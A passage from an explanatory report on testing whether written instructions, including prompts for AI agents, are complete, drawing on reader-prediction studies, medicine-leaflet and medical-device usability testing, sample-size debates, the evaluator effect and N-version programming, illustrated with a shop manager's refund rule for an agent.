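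Several of the studies with high scores had given experts a checklist or similar aid, so Elling and Lentz tested whether a checklist was the reason. They used the leaflet for cinnarizine, a medicine for dizziness and travel sickness, and drew up a list of 28 real problems from earlier tests with 30 readers. Seventeen were passages that readers had misunderstood in a comprehension test, and at least six readers had raised each of the other 11. Eighteen people then looked for problems using a 15-point checklist, which included whether the text gave enough information. They had more than an hour of training, and the person who predicted the problems best would win a prize. Fourteen others competed for a prize without the checklist.

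| | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | 14 |
| Real problems predicted by the average person | 2.1 of 28 | 2.2 of 28 |
| Real problems predicted by at least one person | 20 of 28 | 16 of 28 |

Individuals found about 8% of the problems with or without the checklist. The larger group found more in total because it had more people. The "experts" were advanced students and recent graduates in communication, so experienced professionals might do better, though the professionals in the 1997 study did not do particularly well either.

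Elling and Lentz also tested a tax brochure for young people starting their first job. When readers marked good and bad passages, 49% of the problems they raised concerned whether the brochure gave enough information, compared with 27% for experts using the checklist. A second way of collecting readers' comments gave a share of only 30%, so these results don't clearly show that experts are especially bad at noticing what is missing.

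None of these experts had written the texts they judged. The writers knew even more about what the texts meant and, if Hinds is right, would probably have predicted no better, but the studies did not test this. The problems readers report are also an imperfect measure of wrong results. Someone who complains that a leaflet leaves something out may still take the medicine correctly, while a follower who misses the fraud rule won't know there is a problem to report.

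One remedy did work. Karen Schriver trained writers by having them predict the problems in a text and then study transcripts of readers thinking aloud as they struggled with it. After repeated practice, the writers were significantly better at diagnosing problems that came from omissions, and at describing problems from the reader's point of view. Students in Camerer and colleagues' experiment saw only a number after each guess, whereas Schriver's writers saw where a reader went wrong and why, which may explain why feedback helped in one case and not the other. Schriver measured how well writers diagnosed problems in texts they had been given. It is less certain that they would notice the gaps in instructions they had written themselves, and in any case the training needs recordings of real readers. (Tests that produce such recordings are a subject of their own.)

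### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The manager could state the fraud rule in one sentence if reminded of it, but authors also rely on knowledge that they could not state so easily. In the early 1970s Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied how British laboratories copied the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a powerful gas laser first built in Canada. Published articles described the design, but no laboratory in the study got the laser working from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Contact with a go-between who knew the subject but had never built a working laser was not enough, and some laboratories failed even after contact with people who had.

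The length of certain wires was one detail that mattered. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them, and a builder whose wires happened to be short had no reason to mention their length.

Part of the trouble was secrecy between competing laboratories, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. In a later study of measurements on sapphire crystals, Collins separated deliberate concealment from two innocent causes. Sometimes neither side realises which details the other needs, and sometimes experts do something important without knowing that it is important. The manager's three omissions have the first of these innocent causes, so a question from a follower would bring them out. But suppose an experienced clerk always glances at a customer's order history before paying a refund, and this is how the shop avoids refunding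 the same order twice. If she thinks of it as a mere habit, asking her to list the refund rules won't reveal it, but watching an agent refund an order twice might.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel argued that every instruction relies on unstated understanding. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he described asking students to write down an ordinary conversation and, beside it, what the speakers understood each other to be talking about. He then kept asking for more accuracy and detail. The students eventually gave up, because every explanation they wrote contained something else that needed explaining.

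Garfinkel found the same problem with real instructions. Two graduate students were following written rules to code 1,582 patient folders from a psychiatric clinic, to find out how the clinic chose whom to treat. To decide whether a folder fitted a category, they drew on what they already knew about how the clinic worked, which was what the coding was supposed to discover. He thought longer rules would not have removed this reliance, because the coders would have had to interpret those too.

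If this is right, every text would be insufficient for some possible reader. Each reader could still have some text that works for them, and sufficiency for a stated follower requires only one text that works for that follower. The author can stop explaining once they reach something the follower already understands. The manager has to explain "late" but not "refund", "order" or "three days", because any current model can interpret those correctly. This also fits Collins's laboratories, many of which could not build the laser from the articles. Unlike a later reader, they did not already know that the wires had to be short.

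Garfinkel's argument does raise problems for the other parts of the definition. New cases keep arising that the rules don't cover. If a courier leaves a parcel with a neighbour on the promised day and the neighbour hands it over a week later, it is unclear whether the delivery was late. The manager can therefore only claim that her instructions are sufficient for a stated range of orders. She also can't establish by argument what a particular follower already understands, so she has to test this by giving it the text.

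### When the author is a model

Models now write many of the instructions that other models follow, but there is little evidence on whether they leave out the same things as people. A model that has spent an hour with a user is in much the same position as the manager, since it has read a long conversation that the follower will never see. Anthropic described one such case in a 2025 account of its multi-agent research system. The lead agent at first gave its helpers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper then looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. This is an engineering team's anecdote, and the team did not compare the lead agent with a human author.

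Models can also fail by writing too much. In a blog post about a film database, *I Finally Understand Why LLMs Suck at Writing Prompts*, Caulfield describes asking Claude to write prompts that would label films resembling the work of about 200 directors. For Chris Columbus, who directed *Home Alone*, Claude added a list of features, including sentimental family entertainment and cosy suburban settings. With that prompt, the system labelled about one film in ten as similar to Columbus's work. When Caulfield had Claude check the labelled films again, it found no defensible case for two out of three. A prompt that only asked whether a film was reminiscent of the director's work gave better results.

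Caulfield's explanation is that a model fills in details to make a request workable, then writes its guesses into the prompt as if they were requirements. A model doing the task itself can revise such guesses, but an agent that receives them as instructions will tend to obey them. The evidence comes from one person's project and relies on Claude's own judgement of the labels. If the explanation is right, though, a fresh reader would find the longer prompt clear, and only an answer key based on what the user wanted would reveal the error.

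## Usability tests of written procedures with human readers

Authors and experts predict readers' problems so poorly that it is better to watch readers work from the text. Companies that sell medicines and medical devices do this routinely because regulators ask for evidence. The regulators' rules are far more detailed than Anthropic's advice to hand a prompt to a colleague.

In *Reader-focused text evaluation*, a review of methods, Menno de Jong and Peter Jan Schellens distinguish three purposes for these tests. Troubleshooting looks for problems that a writer can fix, verifying checks whether a text is good enough, and the third purpose is choosing between versions. The manager needs troubleshooting while she is still rewriting her refund line, and verifying before the agent starts paying refunds.

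### How to run a test

The tester first decides what counts as success. Under the European Union's guideline on the readability of medicine leaflets, a company defines the key information and writes down the correct answers to the test questions before anyone reads the leaflet. The study *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* describes this guideline as widely used. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives makers of medical devices similar advice in guidance first issued in 2016.

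The FDA's most important condition for test participants is that they represent the people who will use the device, and it excludes the manufacturer's employees except in rare cases. The European guideline excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists because they know too much about medicines. It recommends including people who find written information difficult, because a leaflet that works for them will work for everyone. A pilot with three to six people shows whether the questions make sense.

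Each participant then gets the final text and a realistic task. For devices, the FDA wants the test to reproduce the conditions of real use, including dim lighting or distractions if they matter. Participants may consult the instructions, but nobody tells them to, because real users often don't read them. The tester stays silent. If customers would have a telephone helpline, the test can include one, but the helper must sit outside the room and not guide anyone through the task. In a leaflet test, an experienced interviewer runs the session, but an author can help write the questions and sometimes sit in to learn from it.

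The tester records errors, repeated attempts, signs of confusion and *close calls*, in which someone makes a dangerous mistake but corrects it in time. For example, a clerk testing a refund procedure might press "pay", notice that the amount is wrong and cancel. The log would show no mistake, but the next clerk might not notice the wrong amount.

Testers then interview each participant, asking open questions such as "Was anything confusing?" and asking what caused each error. FDA does not accept interviews as a substitute for observation. A participant may make several errors without noticing them, and so have no complaints. More often, according to FDA, a participant makes no errors on the important tasks but mentions something confusing that could have caused one.

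Finally, the author revises the text and tests it again. Under the European guideline, the new test must use new participants, because the earlier ones have already learned what the leaflet means. If participants in a device test make serious errors and the manufacturer then improves the instructions, it needs new test data to show FDA that the improvement worked.

### Which methods reveal which gaps

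Some methods collect readers' comments, and others check what readers do. In the *plus-minus method*, readers mark passages they like with a plus and passages they dislike with a minus, then explain the marks in an interview. In *thinking aloud*, readers say what comes to mind as they read or work. These methods were popular well before anyone had tested them thoroughly. De Jong and Schellens wrote in *Toward a document evaluation methodology* (2000) that research on how well evaluation methods work was only beginning.

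Three years later, Pander Maat and Lentz's *Waarom het lezersprotocol zo'n goede methode is om begrips-problemen op te sporen* compared the two methods on the leaflet for Teveten, a blood-pressure medicine. Fifteen people used each method and then took an unannounced multiple-choice test. One question was whether someone sensitive to red iron oxide could take the 600 mg tablets. To answer it, readers had to combine a warning about ingredients with an ingredient list elsewhere in the leaflet. The researchers counted each wrong answer or "I don't know" as a comprehension problem and checked whether that reader had complained about the passage earlier.

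Readers who thought aloud had complained about 17 of their 78 problems (22%), and those using the plus-minus method about 8 of 93 (9%). In a second study, which used the leaflet for cinnarizine, thinking aloud detected 18% of problems, and Focus, a program that lets readers click on a passage and type a comment, detected 13%. The difference was not significant.

Even with the better method, readers did not flag about four out of five misunderstandings, and about half of their complaints concerned points they then got right. These percentages may not carry over to other texts. The questions covered only some passages, and two-thirds of the participants had a higher education. But anyone who tests a prompt by asking a colleague whether it is clear will probably miss many misunderstandings.

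Thinking aloud was better than the plus-minus method and Focus at identifying the passages that troubled many people. Passages that more readers complained about while thinking aloud also produced more wrong answers, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 in the two studies. For the other two methods, the correlations were close to zero.

To find out why thinking aloud has an advantage, Pander Maat and Lentz had 48 students comment on a shortened leaflet, either after every sentence or after every paragraph. Students made 292 negative comments when they commented after every sentence and 170 when they commented after every paragraph. Reading the text aloud made no difference, so the advantage seems to come from commenting immediately. But the students who waited for the end of a paragraph commented more on the structure of the text, so a long prompt may need to be tested both ways.

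Test results also depend on whether the reader has a task. Pander Maat and Lentz describe a small study by Dieli (1986) of a manual, in which people who read aloud and commented revealed more problems with particular passages, while people who thought aloud as they used the manual revealed more about whether it worked as a whole. For example, a clerk who only reads the refund line may ask what counts as late, while one who tries to use it may discover that the database has no promised delivery date.

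*Comprehension questions* can catch misunderstandings that readers are unaware of, which is why Pander Maat and Lentz recommend always adding them to methods that collect comments. But a question can also supply the missing knowledge. A clerk who is asked "Would you refund an order that is under fraud review?" learns that fraud reviews matter. It is safer to show the clerk the whole order record and ask what they would do and why. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) also warns about multiple-choice questions that offer "talk to a doctor" as an answer. People who don't know the answer may choose it because it sounds responsible. In a refund test, clerks might choose "ask a supervisor" for the same reason.

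In *teach-back*, a method from health care, readers explain in their own words what they would do. The European leaflet test includes a similar step. Teach-back shows whether readers have grasped the main idea, but a paraphrase can be as vague as the original. If a clerk says "I'd refund anything late unless it's expensive", they have only replaced "large" with "expensive", and the tester still has to ask for a figure.

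Of these methods, only a *performance test*, in which people carry out the procedure, checks the result directly. The table applies all five methods to the refund line.

| Method | What it would probably reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test | any of the three gaps, if a test order reaches it and the answer key is right | why the clerk made the mistake |
| Thinking aloud | "late" and "large", if the clerk notices a choice | gaps that the clerk fills without noticing |
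| Plus-minus method | wording that strikes the clerk as vague | the same gaps, and small doubts that the clerk has dropped by the interview |
| Comprehension questions | wrong cut-offs, even from a confident clerk | anything the tester didn't think to ask about |
| Teach-back | a misunderstood goal or a forgotten step | differences hidden behind the same vague word |

Only the performance test is likely to reveal that the fraud rule is missing. A comprehension question could reveal it only if someone who knows the rule writes the question.

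### Medicine leaflets and labels

In the European Union, the leaflet of any medicine authorised since 30 October 2005 must reflect consultations with patients. The law does not specify a method, but the readability guideline describes one in which participants answer 12 to 15 questions in an interview of up to 45 minutes. The company revises the leaflet and repeats the test until a group of 10 gives satisfactory results, then tests another 10 people to confirm them.

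For each question, 90% of participants must find the information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. That makes 81% overall, which the guideline treats as 16 people out of 20. A good result on one question cannot make up for a bad result on another. But the 16 people can be different for each question. With 15 questions and four errors allowed on each, a leaflet could pass even if every participant got three questions wrong.

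The American rule for labels on medicines sold without a prescription is stricter about chance. The company sets a target for each main message in advance, depending on how serious a misunderstanding would be. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who understand must be above the target. If the target is 80% and 16 out of 20 people answer correctly, the interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so the label fails. With only 20 participants, all of them would have to answer correctly. (How many readers a test needs is a separate question.)

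FDA also wants studies to include enough participants with low literacy that their results can be examined separately, and it wants companies to measure literacy with a reading test because years of schooling are a poor measure of it. Similarly, someone writing a prompt for both a large and a small model could report each model's results separately.

Passing such a test doesn't prove that people will use the medicine correctly. A pregnant shopper may understand that a medicine is unsuitable during pregnancy and still take it. FDA warns that data from label comprehension studies "do not predict consumer behavior", and it often relies on a separate study of actual use to predict that behavior.

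More than ten years after the testing rule was introduced, the European Medicines Agency found in an action plan that the language of leaflets in everyday use was often too complex. Elderly people and people with low literacy had the most trouble, but the problems generally affected all patient groups. The agency did not compare tested leaflets with untested ones, so the leaflets might have been even worse without testing.

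There is some direct evidence that acting on test results helps. Pander Maat and Lentz cite research on the plus-minus method in which revisions based on the problems readers had made texts more effective. According to the European guideline, testing improves a leaflet only if somebody fixes the problems it finds.

### Medical devices

For FDA, a device manufacturer identifies *critical tasks*, those where an error could cause serious harm, and includes all of them in the final test, even those that users rarely perform. FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. The device passes if the test shows no errors or problems that could cause serious harm and that a better design could remove or reduce. FDA sets no minimum success rate. If one nurse in 15 makes a dangerous mistake, the manufacturer has to find out why,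 even though 93% of the nurses did not make it.

Participants may think aloud in earlier tests but not in this one, because real users don't talk through their work and talking might change what participants do. Their training must resemble real users' training, and the test should come some time afterward so that they can forget some of it. When testers can't safely stage a danger, such as using a device in an oxygen-rich room, FDA accepts questions about what the user knows instead.

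FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) replaced the 2016 version in August. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the new version does not fundamentally change what FDA expects of these tests. Separate guidance from May 2026 covers when manufacturers should submit the results. Lenz explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) that this depends first on whether any critical tasks are new or affected by a change, and then on how complex the device is to use, its record in use and how well existing safeguards control the risks.

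Measuring how much safer this testing makes devices would be hard, because manufacturers can't readily sell an untested high-risk device for comparison. FDA prefers manufacturers to design a hazard out, for example with a connector that won't fit the wrong part. Its second choice is a safeguard such as an alarm or a lock, and it ranks written instructions and warnings last because users may forget or never see them. For the refund agent, designing the hazard out would mean making the payment tool reject any order under fraud review. The written rule would still be useful, but a gap in it would no longer cost the shop money.

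### Emergency procedures at nuclear plants

Operators in a nuclear control room follow written procedures in an emergency. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had plants rewrite these procedures. In its plan for reviewing them, the NRC asks each applicant to describe its program for *verification and validation*. Verification checks that a procedure is technically correct and follows the plant's rules for writing procedures. Validation checks that operators can use it to bring the plant under control.

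In the validation plan that the firm OEI prepared for the Nine Mile Point 1 reactor in New York State, operators work through accident scenarios in a simulator while observers fill in checklists, and the operators complete questionnaires. The plan includes training for the participants, which makes sense because real operators are highly trained, but would be wrong for testing a leaflet, whose readers get no training. The plan sets no pass mark like the European 16 out of 20, but it provides forms for reporting discrepancies in the procedures and recording how the plant resolved them.

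The regulator then checks whether plants have done this properly. According to NRC's *Task HF4*, it began auditing the rewritten procedures in 1984 and, after several audits, issued a notice to the industry in 1986 about deficiencies in the plants' programs for rewriting them. Such audits show whether a plant followed the process, but not whether validated procedures lead to fewer mistakes in a real emergency. Real emergencies are too rare for an easy comparison.

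Separating verification from validation would help the manager too. The fraud team can verify her line against the shop's policies, and would find the missing rule in minutes. Clerks can validate it by working through test orders, and would find a missing delivery date that the fraud team might overlook.

### Testing the refund line

In a hypothetical test, the manager recruits several temporary workers who are new to the shop and don't know the fraud rule. She and the fraud team choose 12 past orders and write down the correct result for each. The set includes an order that arrived two days late, a late $250 order and the $40 order under fraud review. Each worker gets the line "refund late orders and escalate large refunds", a copy of the order database and a practice payment tool.

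One worker refunds the order that was two days late and another does not. Two pay the $250 refund, one of them after hesitating for a minute. All of them refund the $40 order, and nobody mentions that order until the interviewer asks how they decided. One worker had noticed "review: open" in the record but thought it meant a product review the customer had started to write, a reading the manager had not thought of.

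She rewrites the line: "Refund an order if it arrived more than three days after the promised date. If the refund is above $200, send it to a supervisor instead of paying. Never refund an order while its fraud review is open." She also renames the database field, then tests the new text on new workers with some new orders.

One of these is a late $500 order under fraud review. Some workers send it to a supervisor because it is above $200, while others leave it alone because of the fraud rule. Both readings are reasonable, since sending a refund to a supervisor is not the same as paying it. But the supervisor might approve it, assuming that somebody has already checked for fraud. The manager adds a rule that such orders go to the fraud team, then tests again.

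She can use different pass rules for different mistakes. For refunds paid a day earlier than the shop's rule allows, she may accept a percentage pass mark, as in the European test. FDA's rule for devices is a better model for refunds paid while under fraud review, and a single such refund should be enough reason for her to revisit the text or the payment tool.

### When a person stands in for an agent

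These rules all cover tests in which people try out texts written for people. FDA's standard requires participants to represent the real users, so a test with clerks could not validate instructions for an AI agent. Such a test can still be used for troubleshooting, and it is more useful the more closely the clerks' situation matches the agent's.

The clerk needs the agent's tools and data in the same form the agent gets them. Suppose the clerks' usual screen shows a red banner on orders under fraud review, but the agent's search tool returns only the date, price and delivery status. A clerk using that screen would see a warning that the agent never gets. The clerk should also have whatever else the harness supplies, such as tool descriptions and skill files. If these run to hundreds of pages, though, a person can't read them all before starting and may miss a rule that the agent would have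 read.

People also apply common sense and caution when they follow instructions. A clerk who sees the same customer claim ten refunds in a week will probably stop and ask someone, whatever the instructions say. A current model may do so too, but the manager can't count on it. The models that Yang, Shi and colleagues tested did not reliably meet most unstated conditional requirements. A clerk's caution can therefore hide a gap in the instructions that would cost money once the agent takes over.

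In other respects the agent knows more. It can probably read a complaint in Portuguese, a timestamp in another time zone or an error message from the payment tool, any of which might confuse a temporary worker. Explaining these things to the clerk avoids false alarms, as long as the explanation doesn't reveal the shop's rules. Under FDA's label guidance, interviewers give scripted answers to participants' questions, and the tester could do the same here. The script could include an explanation of a date format, but the answer to every question about refunds would be "Do what you think the instructions require." The tester should still write down those questions, because the agent may face the same uncertainty and have nobody to ask.

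Human readers and agents also differ in what they remember. A clerk who works through 12 orders gets used to the database and may settle on one meaning of "large" after the third. An agent that starts a new session for every order has to interpret the word each time, and may interpret it differently. FDA deals with a similar problem in tests of defibrillators sold to the public, where participants use the device only once because someone who needs it in an emergency won't have practised. If the agent will handle each order in a new session, the manager learns most from each worker's first order, so she should give each worker a different order first.

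Interviews help her decide which results to check with the agent. If a clerk makes a mistake, she should run the same order through the agent to see whether it makes the same mistake. She should also run some of the orders the clerk handled correctly, especially if the clerk says something like "I just had a bad feeling about that customer."

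## How many readers a test needs and whether two tests agree

The manager's test with temporary workers left open how many she should recruit. Regulators ask for 15 or 20 participants, but software and website designers often hear that five are enough. The figure of five comes from two sets of studies published in the early 1990s.

### Where the five-user rule comes from

Robert Virzi tested an electronic calendar on 20 undergraduates, who ran into 40 problems, and a voicemail system on 12 people from the general population, who ran into 13. He then drew many random groups of different sizes from these participants and counted the problems each group would have revealed. According to Fox (2015), four or five people revealed, on average, about 80% of the problems found by all the participants together.

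In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted the discovery formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to data from eleven studies. In five of these, people tried out software such as a word processor. In the other six, called heuristic evaluations, reviewers judged an interface against general design principles without watching anyone use it. The chance p that one more person reveals a given problem averaged 0.31. At that rate, five people reveal 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of the problems.

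The two results support each other less than they seem to, because Virzi's calendar test is one of the eleven studies. His 80% is also a share of the problems that 12 or 20 people revealed, so it leaves out any problem that none of them met. The average of 0.31 covers very different products. For the calendar, p was 0.32, but for an office package that combined several programs it was 0.12, so five users would have revealed less than half of the package's problems. Fifteen people tried the package and revealed 145 problems, but only one person had met 76 of them, so a sixteenth person would probably have revealed more.

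### When five users were not enough

In 2001 Jared Spool and his colleagues presented *Five Users is Nowhere Near Enough*. The SIGCHI Bulletin (2001) reported that 18 users had failed to reveal even half of the problems the team predicted on one website. Perfetti, in *Eight is Not Enough*, describes the test for Spool's firm, User Interface Engineering. The 18 participants, who regularly bought music online, each listed CDs they wanted and received money to buy them from an online shop. The firm had expected eight people to reveal 85% of the problems, but the 18 met 247 obstacles, and the firm estimated that the site had more than 600.

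Perfetti writes that the first five shoppers revealed 35% of all the problems, but this must mean 35% of the 247 found, or about 86. If it meant 35% of the estimated 600, the first five would have revealed 210 and the other 13 only 37, fewer than three each, whereas Perfetti reports more than five new obstacles per shopper. The first five therefore revealed only about 14% of the estimated 600, which implies a p of about 0.03, a tenth of Nielsen and Landauer's average. The table shows how much difference that makes if the formula holds.

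| Test | p | Share that five users reveal | Users needed to reveal 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Nielsen and Landauer's studies | 0.31 | 84% | about 5 |
| Office package | 0.12 | 47% | 15 |
| Music shop (calculated from Perfetti's figures) | 0.03 | 14% | more than 60 |

The last row is rough, since it depends on an estimate of how many obstacles nobody found.

Even where five users are enough on average, a particular group of five may not be. For *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), Laura Faulkner tested 60 people and drew random groups from them. The 100 groups of five found 85% of the problems on average, according to a passage that King (2004) quotes. That is almost exactly what the rule predicts, but some groups found 99% and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. A tester normally runs only one group and can't tell from its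 results whether it was a lucky one. Cockton describes a similar study of 12 users, in which different random groups of six would have given very different impressions of which problems existed, how common they were and how much they mattered.

### Why the results differ

The tasks explain much of the difference between the music shop and the earlier tests. According to the SIGCHI Bulletin, usability tests traditionally gave everyone the same well-defined tasks, but no two of Spool's shoppers looked for the same product. A test can reveal a problem only if someone reaches it. Suppose one shopper in 20 uses a gift voucher, and the voucher page confuses half of those who do. Then p is 0.025, and five shoppers buying whatever they like have a 12% chance of revealing the problem. If the tester asks all five to pay with a voucher, the chance is 97%.

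A study by Lindgaard and Chattratichart (2007) supports this explanation. According to a summary by Human Factors International, the number of tasks participants attempted was a better predictor of how many problems a test found than the number of participants was. Fixed tasks also make a test look more thorough than it is. If everyone does the same three things, five people may well reveal nearly all the problems with those three things, but the test gives no information about the rest of the product.

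Some problems are also easier to run into than others, even when everyone has the same task, so a calculation from the average p is too optimistic, as it was for gaps. For this reason, *Sample Size in Usability Studies* (2012) rejects both the five-user rule and a later rule of "10±2" users, calling such numbers "strictly hocus-pocus". It argues that tests need many more people than is usually assumed.

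A tester can roughly judge progress by how often problems repeat. When most of the problems a new participant reveals are already on the list, the test has probably found the common ones for those tasks. In the music shop test, the number of repeats didn't rise as testing went on, which was a sign that 18 people were too few.

### Whether two evaluators find the same problems

A usability test's results also depend on its evaluators, who watch the participants and decide what counts as a problem. Evaluators often disagree. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators separately study the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 different problems the evaluators listed, only 20% were on all four lists and 46% were on just one. For severe problems, the figures were 41% and 22%.

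The effect also occurs among experienced professionals. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 of them analysed recordings of test sessions. Nine analysed sessions with a moderator, and ten analysed sessions without one. On average, each professional reported about a third of the problems found by their group. For problems that at least one person considered critical or serious, the share was 50% in the first group and 40% in the second. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% in one group and 30% in the other were rated critical by one professional and minor by another.

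Hertzum and Jacobsen had earlier reviewed eleven studies of the effect in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found that agreement between two evaluators of the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. The usual measure is the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either list, averaged over all pairs of evaluators. Agreement can be low because each evaluator missed many problems, even if they never contradicted each other. If two evaluators each find a third of the problems independently, one-ninth of the problems will be on both lists and five-ninths on at least one, so their agreement will be only 20%.

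Rolf Molich's Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE) studies compare whole professional teams. In the fourth, CUE-4, 17 teams independently evaluated the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York, nine by testing it with users and eight by expert review. They reported 340 different issues. Of these, 205 (60%) were reported by only one team each, and just nine by more than half of the teams. User tests and expert reviews gave practically the same results. This need not contradict the finding that Dutch experts predicted few of the problems readers had with leaflets, because CUE-4 compared what the two kinds of team reported and had no independent list of real problems to check them against.

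The teams probably disagreed partly because they worked in different ways. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues write in *Is What You See What You Get?* that evaluators tend to uncover different problems when they use different methods, tasks or users, or look at different parts of an interface. But evaluators can disagree even when they watch the same sessions. In CUE-9, 35 professionals received the same five videos of people using a car rental website. Molich reports that they found more than 200 problems, and that more than half of the professionals found only a few of these.

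Part of the disagreement may come from how problems are matched. If one evaluator writes "the price is confusing" and another writes "the user didn't see that tax was extra", somebody has to decide whether these are the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators match the problems they had found, first alone and then in teams, and had ten experts match them too. All three ways of matching gave similar levels of agreement between evaluators, around 40%, but they differed fundamentally over *which* problems matched. An estimate of undiscovered gaps based on the overlap between two lists therefore depends on a judgement that other people might make differently.

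Hertzum and Jacobsen trace the effect to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Evaluators agree more when they measure something definite. *Rent a Car in Just 0, 60, 240 or 1,217 Seconds?* describes CUE-8, in which 15 teams measured the usability of a car rental site. Their methods differed widely, but teams with similar approaches often reached similar results.

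### The case for small tests

Supporters of small tests can answer much of this by pointing out that a usability test has no natural stopping point, because almost any website has something that somebody will dislike. If there are practically unlimited minor problems, two competent teams can each report a few dozen with hardly any overlap, and neither has necessarily missed anything important.

The evidence only partly supports this. Evaluators agree more about severe problems, and Virzi found that user tests reveal severe problems more readily than minor ones. But in CUE-4, 61 of the 205 issues that only one team reported were serious or critical, and Spool's firm found many serious problems only with its later shoppers. Because the professionals disagreed so much about severity, one harsh judge may explain some of the 61 ratings, but it's hard to believe that this explains all of them.

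The stronger part of the reply concerns the purpose of testing. Nielsen (2000) recommends spending a budget for 15 users on three tests of five, with a redesign after each, because the goal is to improve the design rather than document its weaknesses. Splitting the budget loses little, since any original problem that nobody has found and fixed remains in the next version for later users to find. It also tests the revisions, which a single test of 15 users would not. Ten users could find problems introduced by the first revision, and five could find those introduced by the second. At a p of 0.31, they would find about 98% and 84% of these problems, respectively.

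The best size for each test depends on the cost of a revision. Nielsen and Landauer gave an example in which a test costs $3,000 to set up and $1,000 per user, and finding a problem is worth $15,000. In a single test of a medium-to-large project, even the fifteenth user would be worth the cost, but the return per dollar was highest at about three users. When they assumed that each new version cost another $20,000 to build, the return was highest at about seven. Rewriting the refund line costs almost nothing, which favours very small tests and frequent revisions.

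This argument applies to troubleshooting but not to verifying that the finished text is safe. Only the last five people have read the final version. If all five correctly decline to refund the $40 order under fraud review, the true share of such people who would refund it could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 15 people, the FDA's minimum for each group of device users, it could be as high as 18%.

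### What carries over to instructions for agents

Nearly all of these figures come from websites and software, and none of the studies used AI agents. The 0.31 figure is therefore no guide to how many followers a prompt needs, and the office package and music shop show that it is unreliable even for software. Users who meet a usability problem often reveal it by hesitating, going back or complaining. A follower that silently fills a gap in the instructions does none of these things, so it may be much less likely to expose the gap, unless the tester checks its result against an answer key.

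The finding about tasks should also apply here, since it depends on what a test covers, not on who takes it. Five workers who handle the same 12 ordinary refunds are like five users doing the same three things. The manager would learn more by giving all of them the few orders she considers risky, so that she can compare their decisions, and giving each worker different orders for the rest of the session. With an agent, she can run hundreds of different orders, because another run costs little compared with another clerk. But if all the runs use one model, they may all interpret an instruction the same way, and they wouldn't reveal that another reader could interpret it differently.

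Nielsen and Landauer also mention that reviewers had much more trouble spotting missing features in a paper mock-up than in a working prototype. That's a good reason to look for missing rules by having a follower carry out the refund line instead of only reviewing it.

The evaluator effect will probably be a problem wherever people read transcripts of agents' work and list what went wrong. It should be much smaller where they check definite results, such as whether the agent paid $40 on order 17. The manager can keep open-ended reading for finding out why a mistake happened, and a second reader is worth having for that. In a simulation reported in the dissertation *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, adding a second evaluator increased the number of severe problems found by 34%. If only one evaluator lists a problem, the manager should rerun the order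 it came from before she dismisses it.

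## Independent human teams working from one specification

Evaluators disagree partly because they have to judge what counts as a problem. Programs are easier to compare. If three programmers each implement the manager's refund line, and two of the programs refund an order that the third does not, the difference is plain and someone only has to find its cause. Programmers also need more from the text than someone skimming it, because they must decide what happens in cases that a skimmer would pass over.

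In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N versions of one program from the same specification. The versions run side by side on the same inputs, and a voting program outputs the majority's answer. The method's inventors wanted reliable software, not a test of specifications, and hoped the teams would make different mistakes, so that correct versions would outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one in a million. Designers of railway signalling, reactor protection and Airbus flight controls have used the technique.

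Developers can also run the versions on the same inputs and compare the results before anyone relies on them, a practice engineers call *back-to-back testing*. Any difference means that at least one version is wrong or that the specification allows both answers.

### Faults that came from the specification

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) surveyed nine such experiments. In most of the early ones, many faults were similar across versions, mainly because of the specification.

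*PODS* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest case, a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good. Back-to-back testing found no design faults, only faults caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in one version and two appeared in two versions. When two versions shared a fault, the majority was wrong, and testing revealed it only because the third team had read the requirements differently. Back-to-back testing would have missed a wrong reading shared by all three teams.

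Faults of this kind also tend to survive other tests. In an experiment at KFK, a German nuclear research centre, three teams wrote a reactor shutdown program. Only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 faults left after acceptance testing did. If those 18 were among the original 104, the teams had removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of the 12 specification faults. A likely reason is that programmers who misread a requirement also misread it when they write their own tests.

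How people handle disagreements between programs also matters. In a later run of PODS, the researchers examined all three programs whenever any result differed, and found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only when a majority vote rejected the faulty result, found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks this difference in procedure may explain part of the gap, because a vote misses the fault whenever the one program that disagrees is correct. A manager comparing refund programs should investigate every disagreement instead of accepting the majority result.

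The PODS researchers also compared the new programs with the original ones, which they had considered perfect, and found a fault that the originals shared. The teams had worked separately, but they had all used the same incorrect acceptance test, which caused the fault.

### What teams ask while they work

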